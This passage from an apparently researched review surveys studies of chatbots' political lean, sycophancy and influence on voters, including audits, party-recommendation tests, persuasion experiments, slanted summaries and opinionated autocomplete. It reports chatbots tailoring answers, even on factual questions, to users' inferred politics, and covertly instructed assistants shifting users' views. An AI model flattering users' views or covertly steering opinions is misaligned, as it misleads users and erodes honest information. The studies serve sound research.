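The methods above mostly treat lean as a fixed property of the chatbot, but it can also depend on who is asking, because chatbots tend to agree with the user. This behavior, called sycophancy, probably comes partly from training on human ratings, since raters tend to prefer answers they agree with.

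Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, tested how much sycophancy affects the results of the usual questionnaires. They collected 30,990 answers from six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. On the 500 survey questions that most divide Democrats from Republicans, they checked which party's supporters each model's answers resembled more.

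| What the prompt revealed about the asker | Questions on which the models were closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 70–77% |
| A progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| A conservative Republican | 14–43% |

The Republican introduction had a much larger effect than the Democratic one, partly because the answers already leaned left and had less room to move further left. Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that the models also treat an anonymous asker as a liberal. When they asked the models to describe the person behind the questions, 94% of the answers named a researcher, pollster or academic. When they asked which option that person wanted to hear, the models picked the more Democratic one 75% of the time. An audit may therefore partly measure how a model responds to auditors.

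This evidence is limited because a model's account of what the asker wants may not be what drives its answers, as Törnberg and Schimmel acknowledge. The wording of their Republican prompt may also have exaggerated the shift. It began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", which a model could read as an instruction to answer like a conservative Republican.

In *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek play five characters, from a right-wing populist to an anti-establishment leftist, who argued with ChatGPT or Grok about immigration, elections and vaccines. The characters expressed opinions but never named their ideology, because many users never announce theirs. They report that the chatbots moved towards the character's initial view in 60–90% of the conversations.

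Even some answers to factual questions depended on who was asking. After the conversations, Bisbee and colleagues asked whether many illegal immigrants had voted in the 2020 presidential election. ChatGPT gave an explicit "no" to the right-wing populist in about 60–70% of cases, and to the centrist and liberal characters in more than 85%. Asked whether vaccines do more harm than good, it rejected the idea almost every time, whichever character was asking. The researchers suggest that ChatGPT adapts its answer when a question leaves room for hedging, but sticks to the consensus when hedging would look like medical misinformation.

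They describe their estimates as a ceiling, because the characters expressed their politics more clearly and consistently than most real users do. They also analyzed 7,674 political conversations from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. They scored the vocabulary of both the users and the chatbot from −1 (all liberal terms, such as "undocumented worker") to +1 (all conservative terms, such as "illegal immigrant"). A one-point increase in the user's score was associated with a 0.32-point increase in the chatbot's. Sycophancy is one possible explanation, but repeating someone's term doesn't necessarily mean agreeing with them, and people also do it in ordinary conversation.

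*Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* models an adviser that cares about both accuracy and how the user feels, and so tilts its advice towards what the user would like to believe. Users who expect the tilt can discount it, though they still learn less than they would from a franker adviser. The model suggests that the users most at risk are those who underestimate the tilt, because they treat the adviser's agreement as more informative than it is.

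### A common drift or a widening gap

A chatbot with a fixed lean, which argues for the same position with everyone, should draw users towards that position and make them more alike, but a sycophantic chatbot, which backs whatever each user already believes, may move left and right further apart.

A numerical example makes the difference easier to see. Users sit on a scale where 0 is the centre, negative is left and positive is right. A user at position *u* talks to a chatbot that argues for position *a* + *b* × *u*, where *a* is its fixed lean and *b* is how strongly it adapts to the user. In this example, the conversation moves the user a tenth of the way towards that position. Three users start at −30, 0 and 30, and the chatbot has a fixed lean of 10 points to the left (*a* = −10).

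| How the chatbot adapts | Where the users end up | Average | Gap between left and right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all (*b* = 0) | −28, −1, 26 | −1 | 54 |
| Fully (*b* = 1) | −31, −1, 29 | −1 | 60 |
| Beyond the user's own view (*b* = 1.5) | −32.5, −1, 30.5 | −1 | 63 |

The average moves one point to the left in every row because it depends only on the lean. The gap, which started at 60, depends only on how much the chatbot adapts. A chatbot can both lean and adapt, as Bisbee and colleagues found when chatbots recommended news sources. ChatGPT and Grok both suggested more conservative outlets to conservative characters, but Grok recommended conservative outlets, especially Fox News, to a wider range of characters.

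In this model, the gap widens only if the chatbot takes a more extreme position than the user (*b* above 1). Burn-Murdoch's results suggest *b* is usually below 1, since the chatbots pulled even known partisans towards the middle. Most of the evidence for sycophancy shows only that *b* is above 0.

That is reassuring only if users' views move towards the answers they get. A user whose chatbot agrees with them may instead become surer of their view or pick up new arguments for it, and then the gap could widen even with *b* below 1. Audits can't test this because they involve no human users.

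### Advice on which party to vote for

A chatbot's position on a left–right scale is a poor predictor of which party it will recommend. Stephanie Brandl and colleagues tested models from six families, including those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, in February and March 2026, around the time of the Danish election. All the models scored at or to the left of the centre on a questionnaire from the 2022 election, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers*. The team then asked chatbots to recommend parties to fictitious voters, whose views came from real candidates' answers.

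The chatbots recommended the left-wing Red–Green Alliance, the centrist Moderates and the right-wing Liberal Alliance disproportionately often. Some chatbots never gave the Conservatives, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats as a first choice. These last three parties are all on the right, which partly fits a left lean, but a left lean can't explain why the chatbots recommended Liberal Alliance so often.

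The German results fit even less well. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (Atkinson and Saproza, 2026) used a survey of 6,022 people who had voted in the 2025 federal election. Respondents placed themselves on scales from 1 to 11 for taxes and spending, immigration, and climate, and rated each issue's importance from 1 to 5. The study gave Gemini 3 Flash only these numbers and asked it to recommend a party to each person.

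Atkinson and Saproza compared its choices with those of a formula like the ones behind voting advice applications, the websites that match voters with parties. For each party, the formula multiplies the distance between voter and party on every issue by the issue's importance and adds up the results. It then recommends the party with the lowest total. The party positions come from a survey of experts.

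| | Voted for it | Formula recommended it | Gemini recommended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AfD (far right) | 15% | 19% | 29% |
| Die Linke (far left) | not compared here | 5% | 2% |

Gemini recommended the same party as the formula for just under 70% of voters, but it recommended the AfD about one and a half times as often as the formula did. Most of the extra AfD recommendations went to people the formula had matched with the centre-right CDU/CSU or the pro-market FDP. Comparing Gemini with the formula is fairer than comparing it with actual votes, because people also vote for reasons outside these three issues.

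Atkinson and Saproza don't know why Gemini favoured the AfD. One possibility they suggest is that it rated the CDU/CSU as less restrictive on immigration than the experts did. A small error of this kind can change which party is recommended. For example, an invented voter is at 9 on immigration, where 11 is the most restrictive, and gives the issue an importance of 5. Party P is at 8 and party Q is at 11, so immigration adds 5 (1 × 5) to P's total and 10 (2 × 5) to Q's. If the other two issues add 7 for P and 5 for Q, the totals are 12 and 15, and P is recommended because its total is lower. But if the chatbot puts P at 7, P's total rises to 17 and Q is recommended.

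Gemini's advice was still useful by the researchers' standard. On the three issues, just over half of the voters were closer to the party it recommended than to the one they had chosen, and about 12% were further away. The gains were larger for people with little interest in politics. However, real users don't describe themselves in numbers, and their earlier chats may affect the answer.

### The makers' own tests

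Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes an automated test of even-handedness, meaning equal depth, engagement and quality for opposing political views. An LLM grades the answers in pairs. Fortune (2025) reports scores of 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. According to eWeek's *Anthropic*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned opposing views in 28% of its answers and Grok 4 in 34%.

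These scores look far better than the Washington Post's results, but only partly because the model versions are newer. A chatbot can pass Anthropic's test by writing equally good essays for either side on request, even if it gives only one side when someone asks a neutral question. Since most political messages to chatbots ask for information, the test can miss the kind of lean that voters are most likely to encounter.

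The choice of grader also affects the results. Claude did the original grading, and Anthropic then had GPT-5 grade a sample of 250 prompts. The two disagreed most about Llama 4, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed when one answer was polite and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. Brookings criticises both Anthropic and OpenAI for revealing too little about their tests. OpenAI, for instance, gave few details of how it developed its 500 prompts.

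Anthropic's more recent results are less specific. In June 2026, the company reported that its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models performed similarly to earlier ones on prompts about "bias and integrity", a category that includes political even-handedness. In September, it described Mythos 5.1's results on a wider set of safety tests as mixed, with somewhat more undesirable responses to harmful requests. Anthropic also tested whether Claude Opus 4.7 helped with legitimate election requests and declined harmful ones. The model responded appropriately 100% of the time, but the test did not measure which side its answers favoured.

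Any of these scores can also go out of date without notice. In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024. Some answers drifted gradually and others changed suddenly, and the researchers could not match every change to an announced update. Every model they tested with statements such as "I am a Democrat" also changed its answers to some extent. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Adam Berinsky, Chara Podimata and Charles Stewart III are now tracking answers about the 2026 races. They told Hsu, in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*, that it was too early for definitive conclusions about systematic bias.

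## Conversations with chatbots that had no instruction to persuade

Only experiments with people can show whether chatbots' answers change anyone's mind, because audits measure just what the chatbots write. Several teams have had people discuss politics with chatbots that weren't instructed to persuade them. Potter and colleagues appear to have been the first, in May and June 2024, when Joe Biden was still the presumptive Democratic nominee for president.

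### Five exchanges about Biden and Trump

Potter and colleagues recruited 935 registered American voters from an online panel, with quotas of 30% Republicans, 30% Democrats and 40% independents. All of them divided 100% between Biden and Trump according to how strongly they leaned towards each. Then 695 of them had five exchanges with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 or GPT-4 Turbo and divided the 100% again. Before the first exchange, they explained why they preferred their candidate. The model's input included this explanation, and therefore their preference, from the start.

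The instructions never mentioned persuasion, but they changed the models' behaviour a good deal. To make the conversations livelier, Potter and colleagues told the models to lead the discussion, to keep it on a subjective comparison of the two men, to include "your own subjective thoughts" in every reply, and never to reveal these instructions.

In one published conversation, a participant complained that Biden was too passive. Claude answered that Biden's "more measured, consensus-building approach" might be what the country needed. It credited Trump for the economy before the pandemic, but added that his trade wars and tax cuts had increased the deficit. A voter who asks Claude for advice today may first get a refusal, as Mia Taylor did in Los Angeles, so the experiment tests a more opinionated chatbot than the one most people use.

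Participants moved towards Biden on average, but the movement came almost entirely from people who did not already support him:

| Starting position | People | Average share for Biden, before and after | Moved towards Biden | Moved towards Trump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden supporters | 317 | 93.1%, 93.1% | 21 | 23 |
| Neutral | 66 | 50.0%, 54.2% | 16 | 2 |
| Trump supporters | 312 | 8.1%, 10.6% | 58 | 15 |

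Four out of five participants gave the same answer both times. The 58 Trump supporters who moved toward Biden did so by 16 points on average, so the small overall shift came from sizeable changes in a few people.

Most of these changes did not affect anyone's preferred candidate. If everyone above 50% for a candidate is counted as a vote for that candidate, Biden led by 317 to 312 before the conversations and by 333 to 301 afterwards. His margin grew from 0.7% to 4.6% of the sample because 36 people changed category. The neutral participants, less than a tenth of the sample, accounted for a net 14 of the 27 votes added to his lead. When Potter and colleagues counted everyone between 40% and 60% as undecided, the margin still grew, from 0.3% to 3.7%, so the result does not depend on people who were at or very near 50%.

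Trump supporters became a little warmer to Biden, while Biden supporters' average did not move. This difference suggests that the conversations had a real effect. Careless answering could produce part of the Trump supporters' shift, because random variation can move someone who starts near 0% for Biden almost only upwards. But the same variation would also pull Biden supporters down from near 100%, and that did not happen.

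The growth in the margin is only a before-and-after change. Potter and colleagues used the percentages instead to compare the chatbot users with the control group. The 240 people in the control group wrote about why they preferred their candidate, and then about the two men's policies on the economy, healthcare, immigration and foreign affairs. After adjustment for starting positions, Biden's share was 2.3 points higher among people who talked to GPT-4 than among those who wrote, 1.7 points higher with Claude and 1.5 with Llama. Each estimate has a standard error of 0.7 points, so the differences between the models may be due to chance.

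An effect of about 2 points is small compared with the differences between voters. Most participants gave nearly all of their 100% to one candidate, so their answers have a standard deviation (SD) of at least 40 points, which makes the effect about 0.05 SD. The openly persuasive conversation in the experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla had an effect of 0.36 SD.

The control group also has a weakness, because 200 of its 250 original members took part on 6 and 7 June, when nobody was talking to the chatbots. Most participants therefore wrote or chatted depending on when they signed up. The problem is less serious because the two groups had similar demographics and starting views, and each person's change happened within one sitting. But the design is still weaker than assigning everybody at random on the same days.

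A stronger lean toward Biden in a model's replies did not reliably mean more influence on participants. Potter and colleagues had Claude rate how far each reply favoured Biden or Trump, and it rated Llama's replies the most pro-Biden and GPT-4's the least. Among neutral participants, Llama raised Biden's share to 57%, while GPT-4 made no clear difference. But among Trump supporters, Llama raised it by less than 1 point, while GPT-4 and Claude raised it by more than 3.

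The participants' comments suggest a reason. Opponents may be put off by a heavy slant but not notice a lighter one. One Trump supporter complained, "Your AI sounded like a democrat", while another participant praised an AI for making valid points against Biden and said it "wasn't biased". However, only about 22 neutral people talked to each model, and among Trump supporters the link between a reply's slant and how much the person shifted was too weak to distinguish from chance.

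The conversations also made people like both candidates more. On a scale from 0 to 10, Biden's rating rose by 0.28 and Trump's by 0.12, while neither changed clearly in the control group. Even the pro-Biden models said some good things about Trump, and some Biden supporters mentioned these points afterwards. Potter and colleagues can't tell which feature of the conversations changed people's views, since the models were opinionated, polite and informative all at once.

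### A chat box beside a policy question

In everyday use, people more often ask a chatbot for facts than for its opinion of a candidate. Aldahoul and colleagues studied a situation closer to everyday use in January and February 2025, with 1,500 people from Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants. Each person answered four yes-or-no questions, one each on gun control, immigration, healthcare and policing. The researchers randomized separately for each question whether a chat box appeared beside it. The same person could therefore be in the treated group for one question and the control group for the next, which lets the researchers compare people with themselves.

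Participants who got a chat box had to spend at least three minutes on the question. The chatbot's greeting suggested asking for an explanation of the proposal, its pros and cons, a debate, or a list of its supporters and opponents. Participants sent 3.3 questions on average. They asked for information in two-thirds of their messages, argued with the chatbot in 14.6%, and asked for its own position in only 3.5%.

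The choice of models was less natural. For each topic, Aldahoul and colleagues picked a model that had given extreme answers to a questionnaire. They used GPT-4o for guns and healthcare, where its answers were left-wing, including support for a ban on assault rifles. For immigration they used a very small version of Llama, whose answers supported halving legal immigration. For policing they used Mistral Nemo, whose answers opposed a national register of officers investigated for misconduct. The researchers then checked whether participants' answers matched the model's questionnaire answer, which they never saw.

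A chat box made people 5 percentage points more likely to agree with the model, on average across all four topics in the researchers' preferred analysis. The paper's abstract presents this average as a maximum ("as much as 5 percentage points"), but the largest effects were 8 points on policing and 7 on immigration. The average was 4.2 points in a simpler analysis. Allowing for chance alone, the true average could be anywhere from about 2 to 8 points.

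The two largest effects were both in a conservative direction, because the models' positions on those topics were conservative. So even if most chatbots lean left overall, they can move people to the right on a particular issue. The 5 points are best read as the effect of a chatbot with a strong position on the exact question a person asks. A chatbot with a weaker position would presumably have less effect. Few voters are likely to use the smallest version of Llama to ask about immigration.

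On a yes-or-no question, 5 percentage points are at least 0.1 SD, about twice the effect that Potter and colleagues measured. One reason may be that people probably hold firmer views on Donald Trump than on importing prescription drugs, one of the healthcare questions. The control condition may also have contributed. People without a chat box took a median of 16 seconds to answer, while people with one took almost four minutes, so the comparison mixes the chatbot's influence with the effect of thinking about the question for longer. Somebody who spends four minutes on a proposal to halve legal immigration might change their mind without a chatbot. Participants also didn't answer the questions beforehand, so there is no way to tell which of them changed their minds.

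Aldahoul and colleagues also report that agreement rose by a little over 1 point for each question a person asked. This adds little to the main result and is weak evidence that more conversation leads to more influence. People without a chat box count as having asked zero questions, so most of the per-question increase restates the 5-point difference (3.3 questions at 1.4 points each come to 4.6 points). People also decided for themselves how much to ask, and those who asked more may have been more open to changing their minds.

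The effect was 3.9 percentage points in the experiment's January wave of 1,000 people and 7.0 points in its February wave of 500, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Who was easier to move

In 18 statistical tests, Aldahoul and colleagues found no significant difference in persuasion by interest in politics, number of news sources or familiarity with chatbots. They had expected persuasion to work best on people who know and care little about politics, as political scientists usually do.

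The tests were too imprecise to rule out such differences. The chatbot's effect fell by 0.3 percentage points (standard error 1.4) for each step up the scale of political interest. Over three steps, the effect on the most interested people could plausibly be anywhere from 9 points smaller to 7 points larger than the effect on the least interested, and a difference at either end of that range would be larger than the average effect.

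Potter and colleagues found a similar pattern in their 2024 experiment. Biden's share rose by 1.4 points among people who followed political news and by 2.1 among those who did not. The rise varied more with attitudes to AI, from 2.6 points among people more excited than concerned about it to 1.0 among those who distrusted it. These four figures are only suggestive because they are before-and-after changes without a control group.

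### Sixty-five proposals and six models

DeliberationBench, by Hewitt and colleagues, changed the models less than any of the other experiments. In the policy conversations, the models' only standing instruction was not to reveal their name or maker. The 4,088 participants, Americans recruited through Prolific, each rated a set of proposals from 0 (oppose) to 10 (support), talked to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1, and then rated the proposals again. The policy conversations averaged ten minutes and 6.6 participant messages, although only two messages were required.

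The 65 proposals fall under twelve topics. Six are ordinary political topics, such as taxes, benefits, voting rules and energy. The other six are about chatbots, for example whether a chatbot should imitate a human or use a person's past conversations. Talking to a chatbot about anything might change someone's views on how chatbots should behave, so it was important that the control group also talked to one, about travel.

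About 44% of the people who discussed policy said that the chatbot had changed their views. On a scale of 0 to 10, their ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points on the political proposals and 1.30 points on the chatbot proposals. These are averages of absolute changes, so opposite shifts do not cancel out, and the net change could be smaller.

Random variation in people's answers does not cancel out either, and it can be large. If each answer varies around a person's settled view with an SD of 0.8 points, two answers from the same person will differ by about 0.9 points on average even with no influence, which is nearly all of the 0.94.

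Comparing the treated group with the control group solves part of the problem. Hewitt and colleagues found that ratings changed significantly more after policy conversations than after travel conversations, so the policy conversations did have an effect. But the gap between the two groups can understate the size of that effect. Suppose chance moves half of the people in each group up by 1 point and the other half down by 1, and the policy conversation moves everyone in the treated group up by another point. Half of the treated group now goes up by 2 points and the other half does not change. The average absolute change is 1 point in both groups, so the comparison would show no effect.

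The six models moved people by similar amounts, even though participants liked some models more than others. For example, they rated DeepSeek as more accurate, compelling and enjoyable than GPT-5. The models may have much the same influence despite the differences in political lean that audits find. Or the test may have been too weak to detect a difference between them, since only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model.

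### Does agreement with deliberation make the influence benign?

Hewitt and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether chatbots change people's views in a good way. They took all 65 proposals from four deliberative polls held in the United States between 2019 and 2023. In each poll, 393 to 962 citizens discussed the issues with the help of balanced materials and experts. For each proposal, the researchers calculated the average shift in the poll and the average shift after chatbot conversations, so random ups and downs cancel out.

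Proposals that gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after chatbot conversations. If there were no real link, a correlation this strong would appear about 2% of the time for the political proposals and 1% of the time for the chatbot proposals. There was no significant correlation in the travel group, but that group had only about 1,000 members, so a weak one could have gone unnoticed. Still, the contrast suggests that the content of the policy conversations mattered.

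A correlation is an undemanding standard, however. It measures whether the shifts rise and fall together, and it ignores any push that applies to every proposal equally. In this invented example the correlation is perfect:

| Proposal | Shift after deliberation | Shift after chatbot conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth tax | +1.0 | +0.8 |
| Cash grants for all adults | 0.0 | +0.3 |
| Free college tuition | −1.0 | −0.2 |

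The chatbot moves opinion half as far as deliberation does and then adds 0.3 points to every proposal. Since all three proposals come from the left, the extra 0.3 is the kind of political bias people worry about, and the correlation does not detect it. The correlation would also miss a chatbot's bias if deliberation happened to move people in the same direction. Hewitt and colleagues found that the correlation held within each party, which is reassuring about who was affected but solves neither problem.

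The chatbots also failed to bring people's views closer together, which is one of the main benefits of deliberation. In the polls, the SD of answers fell by 0.13 points, and the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican narrowed by 0.31. After the chatbot conversations, the SD rose by about 0.1 and the party gap did not clearly change. The rise in SD was not clearly larger than in the travel group (a difference that size would appear by chance about 7% of the time), so the safest conclusion is only that the chatbots did not bring people's views closer together.

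Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy could be the reason, since a chatbot may be more inclined to agree with the user than a fellow citizen with opposing views. They did not test this. Participants in a deliberative poll also hear from people who will have to live with the same policy and want something else, which does not happen in a chatbot conversation.

Deliberative polls have other limitations as a standard. Someone has to choose what goes into the balanced materials, and Hewitt and colleagues accept that no one can do so from a completely neutral position. Polls also go out of date. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration because the facts had changed since the last poll, yet it is one of the two topics on which Aldahoul and colleagues found the largest effects. For reasons like these, Hewitt and colleagues advise against training models to match the polls and recommend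 investigating large differences one by one. They would be most concerned about a difference that benefits the company behind the chatbot. Their own list includes several proposals on which such a difference could arise, such as whether chatbots should use data about a person's online activity.

The results weaken the worry that chatbots push people towards policies they would reject after careful discussion. On these proposals, the average push was mostly in the same direction that discussion had moved other citizens. The same method cannot settle whether it is benign for a chatbot to move somebody from Trump to Biden, because deliberation about policies does not show how support for a candidate should change.

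### An unmodified chatbot beside a flattering one

A newer set of experiments tests the sycophancy explanation more directly. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Steve Rathje and colleagues (2025) measured how extreme people's attitudes were, meaning how far they were from the middle of the scale in either direction. Their first experiment had 1,083 American participants, with fairly similar numbers of Democrats and Republicans (Hedrih, 2026, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*). One group discussed gun control with an unmodified GPT-4o. The second group's chatbot was instructed to validate the person's view, and the third group's to challenge it. The control group talked to a chatbot about owning cats and dogs.

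Iyer (2025) reports in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* that the validating chatbot made attitudes 2.68 points more extreme than in the control group, while the challenging one made them 2.28 points less extreme. The researchers had predicted that the unmodified chatbot would also make attitudes more extreme, but it had no significant effect. This fits with DeliberationBench, where the spread of opinion did not clearly grow relative to the control group.

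Both results are evidence against the idea that an ordinary conversation with a chatbot quickly polarizes people, but they are weak evidence on whether it moves everyone in the same direction. If GPT-4o moved all its users slightly to the left on guns, supporters of gun control would become more extreme and opponents less extreme, and the two changes could cancel out in a measure of extremity. The groups were also fairly small, about 270 people each, so an effect of about a point could easily have gone undetected.

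Participants saw the validating chatbot as unbiased and the challenging one as highly biased. People's judgment of a chatbot's bias therefore seems to depend a good deal on whether it agrees with them, which makes it hard to rely on British users' judgments that their chatbots were neutral.

### How natural the conversations were

Everyday influence happens when a person opens a chatbot and types a question of their own. The three main experiments differ from this in different ways:

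| | Potter and colleagues | Aldahoul and colleagues | Hewitt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot's task | Lead the discussion and give its own views of the candidates | Answer questions about a proposal | Act as a discussion partner |
| How the conversation began | The participant's reasons for preferring a candidate | A greeting with suggested questions | A ready-made message that participants could edit |
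| Required length | Five exchanges | At least three minutes | Two to ten messages |

The conversations about Biden and Trump were the least natural, because the models had to share opinions and steer the discussion. Aldahoul and colleagues came closest to normal chatbot use, since participants mostly asked for information, but the researchers chose models for their extreme positions. Hewitt and colleagues used popular models almost as the public gets them, but they told the model in a ready-made opening message that the user was taking part in a survey. Törnberg and Schimmel found that models adjust their answers to the kind of person who seems to be asking, so this detail could have changed the replies.

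All three experiments also relied on typing, although people increasingly talk to chatbots aloud. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) had British participants discuss feminism aloud with GPT-4o, which they could interrupt as they would a person. The model had no assigned stance in one group. In two others, it was instructed to maintain that feminism had gone too far or not far enough. Researchers could therefore compare unintended influence directly with instructed persuasion, using the same model and topic. A control group recorded a short statement of their own views, which helped separate the chatbot's effect from the effect of putting one's views into words.

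In all of these experiments the researchers chose the topic, so many participants discussed something they would never have asked a chatbot about. The measured effects could be too small, because people who ask their own questions usually want an answer and may be ready to act on it. The effects could also be too large, if people who ask about politics in everyday life already have firm views and mostly want details. The researchers also chose prominent topics, such as the presidency, guns and taxes, on which most people already have some opinion. People may have no opinion on the down-ballot races that voters described to NPR.

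## Summaries and writing help that carry a lean

In the chat logs that Zu analysed, users asked for help with writing or for work on a document, such as a summary, in about a quarter of political messages. Someone who wants an account of a strike, or help tidying a post about abortion, isn't asking for the chatbot's opinion and may not notice if the text contains one.

Some researchers study default text, which a model writes without any instruction to take a side. Others plant a lean by secretly telling the model which side to favour. Studies of planted leans, like studies of instructed persuasion, are a poor guide to the influence of everyday use.

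### A strike and a student protest

In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had 1,912 Americans read short accounts of the Seattle General Strike of 1919, which involved 65,000 workers, and a series of protests in 1968 by student groups who wanted courses on the history and cultures of students of colour. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to read either Wikipedia's accounts or one of three versions written by GPT-4o.

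For the default version, the researchers told GPT-4o only to act as a historian and teacher. For the liberal and conservative versions, they told it to adopt political opinions based on survey data. All the accounts were factually accurate. Participants then gave their views on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

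| Account | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia, before rounding | Difference in SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.10 | +0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | +0.21 | +0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.11 | −0.13 |

The default text had about half the effect of the liberal one. Shu and colleagues describe this change of a tenth of a point as a move from a moderate stance towards a somewhat liberal one, but only because 3.5 lies between the two averages.

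An effect this small is close to the limit of what the experiment could detect. With roughly 480 people per version, chance would typically move the difference by about 0.05 points. When Shu and colleagues looked at liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, the default text made no clear difference in any group, and a further analysis moderately favoured no effect. That is hard to reconcile with the overall result, since the average can't move if none of the groups does. Most likely there is a small effect, and the separate groups were too small to detect it, but the overall result could also be due to chance.

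Wikipedia is a sensible comparison because many people would read it if they didn't ask a chatbot. But it isn't a neutral baseline, so although the experiment shows that GPT-4o's text left readers slightly more liberal than Wikipedia's did, it doesn't show which of the two was slanted.

Both events were also left-wing protests, so any sympathetic account would tend to favour the left. To check this, the researchers had GPT-4o write about other events, including anti-union protests and anti-Black race riots. Those accounts still tended to have a liberal framing, even without the instruction to act as a historian, but nobody tested them on readers.

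The liberal version moved all three groups of readers by about 0.2 points, while the conservative version had a clear effect only on conservatives. One explanation the researchers offer is that the conservative instruction conflicted with the model's own tendencies, which may have made the text less effective.

### Summaries of news and search results

GPT-4o wrote its histories from what it had learned in training, whereas a news summary is based on an article, which may limit how far the summary can drift from it. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) found that default summaries were mostly less slanted than the original articles.

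Summaries of neutral articles still sometimes leaned the same way as the outlet. Among neutral articles from left-leaning outlets, 6% received a left-leaning summary and almost none a right-leaning one. Among those from right-leaning outlets, 9% received a right-leaning summary and 1% a left-leaning one.

The direction of the change also depended on the topic. On guns, the browsers shifted 36% of left-leaning articles towards neutral but only 28% of right-leaning ones, so the coverage overall moved to the right. The gap was larger for Israel and the Middle East, at 45% against 33%. A general leftward lean would not produce this pattern. These figures don't measure the summaries' effect on readers.

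Platforms can also add a lean through their own instructions. The social network X has an "Explain this post" button that asks Grok to add context to a post. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the feature from X's published instructions and ran it on 78 posts about abortion, half of them pro-choice and half pro-life. Of Grok's statements about the pro-choice posts, 35% supported the post and 10% opposed it, while most of its statements about the pro-life posts supported the post and 4% opposed it.

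The researchers then removed X's four guidelines one at a time. The imbalance depended on the one that asked for "truthful and based insights" that challenge mainstream narratives. When they removed it, they could no longer detect a clear bias. This case falls between default text and a planted lean, because users get the feature as X designed it, but the lean comes from a written instruction. That instruction doesn't mention abortion, so X may not have foreseen the effect.

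The best evidence on how AI search summaries affect readers comes from an experiment that slanted the summaries deliberately. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 Americans a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page had four results on benefits, four on harms and four neutral ones. Most participants also saw a 100-word summary of those results written by GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to cover only the benefits or only the harms.

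Readers who saw a summary moved towards its lean by about 0.4 points on a six-point scale, or roughly 0.25 SD, compared with readers of the same page without one. The summary added no facts to the page, and both groups spent about the same time reading, so the effect probably came from which facts the summary picked out and repeated.

The effect on policy views was less consistent. Summaries of harms moved people by 0.34 points on policies such as restricting the sale of raw milk, while summaries of benefits made no clear difference. Position on the page affected attitudes but had no clear effect on policy views. Summaries of benefits had more influence on people who knew little about the topic, which would matter for an obscure ballot measure.

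An effect of 0.25 SD is almost certainly larger than what search engines produce today. A summary that leaves out half of a balanced page is an extreme case, and participants could not click through to the results. The topics were also health issues, and many people are less attached to their views on health than to their party.

Research on such answers began before LLM summaries. Epstein, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, tested whether an answer box above search results, or a spoken reply from a voice assistant, could change voting preferences. Their 1,736 American participants chose between two candidates for prime minister of Australia, an election selected so that they would start out undecided. This makes an effect easier to find, but the results are weak evidence about voters who already know the candidates.

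### An assistant that finishes the sentence

Writing help could change a person's views in another way, because the user puts their name to the words. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) ran the first large test, reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 Americans to reply to an online post with at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others had an assistant based on GPT-3 that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. The researchers had secretly instructed it to argue one side. Participants could accept its suggestions word by word with the tab key.

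People whose assistant favoured social media were twice as likely as the control group to argue for it in their writing, and an assistant that opposed social media had an equally large effect in the other direction. In a later survey, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. Both assistants shifted people's own opinions by about 0.2 SD, less than half their effect on the writing.

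*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two later experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, with 1,485 and 1,097 participants. In the first, people wrote about standardised tests in schools while GPT-3.5 suggested arguments in favour of the tests. In the second, GPT-4's suggestions favoured one side on the death penalty, voting rights for felons, fracking or genetically modified organisms. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view", and the assistant continued that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment.

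Attitudes moved almost half a point towards the assistant's side on a five-point scale. Assuming the answers had an SD of about 1.2 points, that would be a little under 0.4 SD, about twice the effect that Jakesch and colleagues found.

### Why the suggestions might work

Paid participants accepting suggestions to finish sooner explains some of the change in the writing, but not all of it. Jakesch and colleagues found that participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves and accepted only 11.5% whole from the assistant. The assistant's effect on the text was largest among those who finished in under 160 seconds, but it was still clear among those who took four to six minutes.

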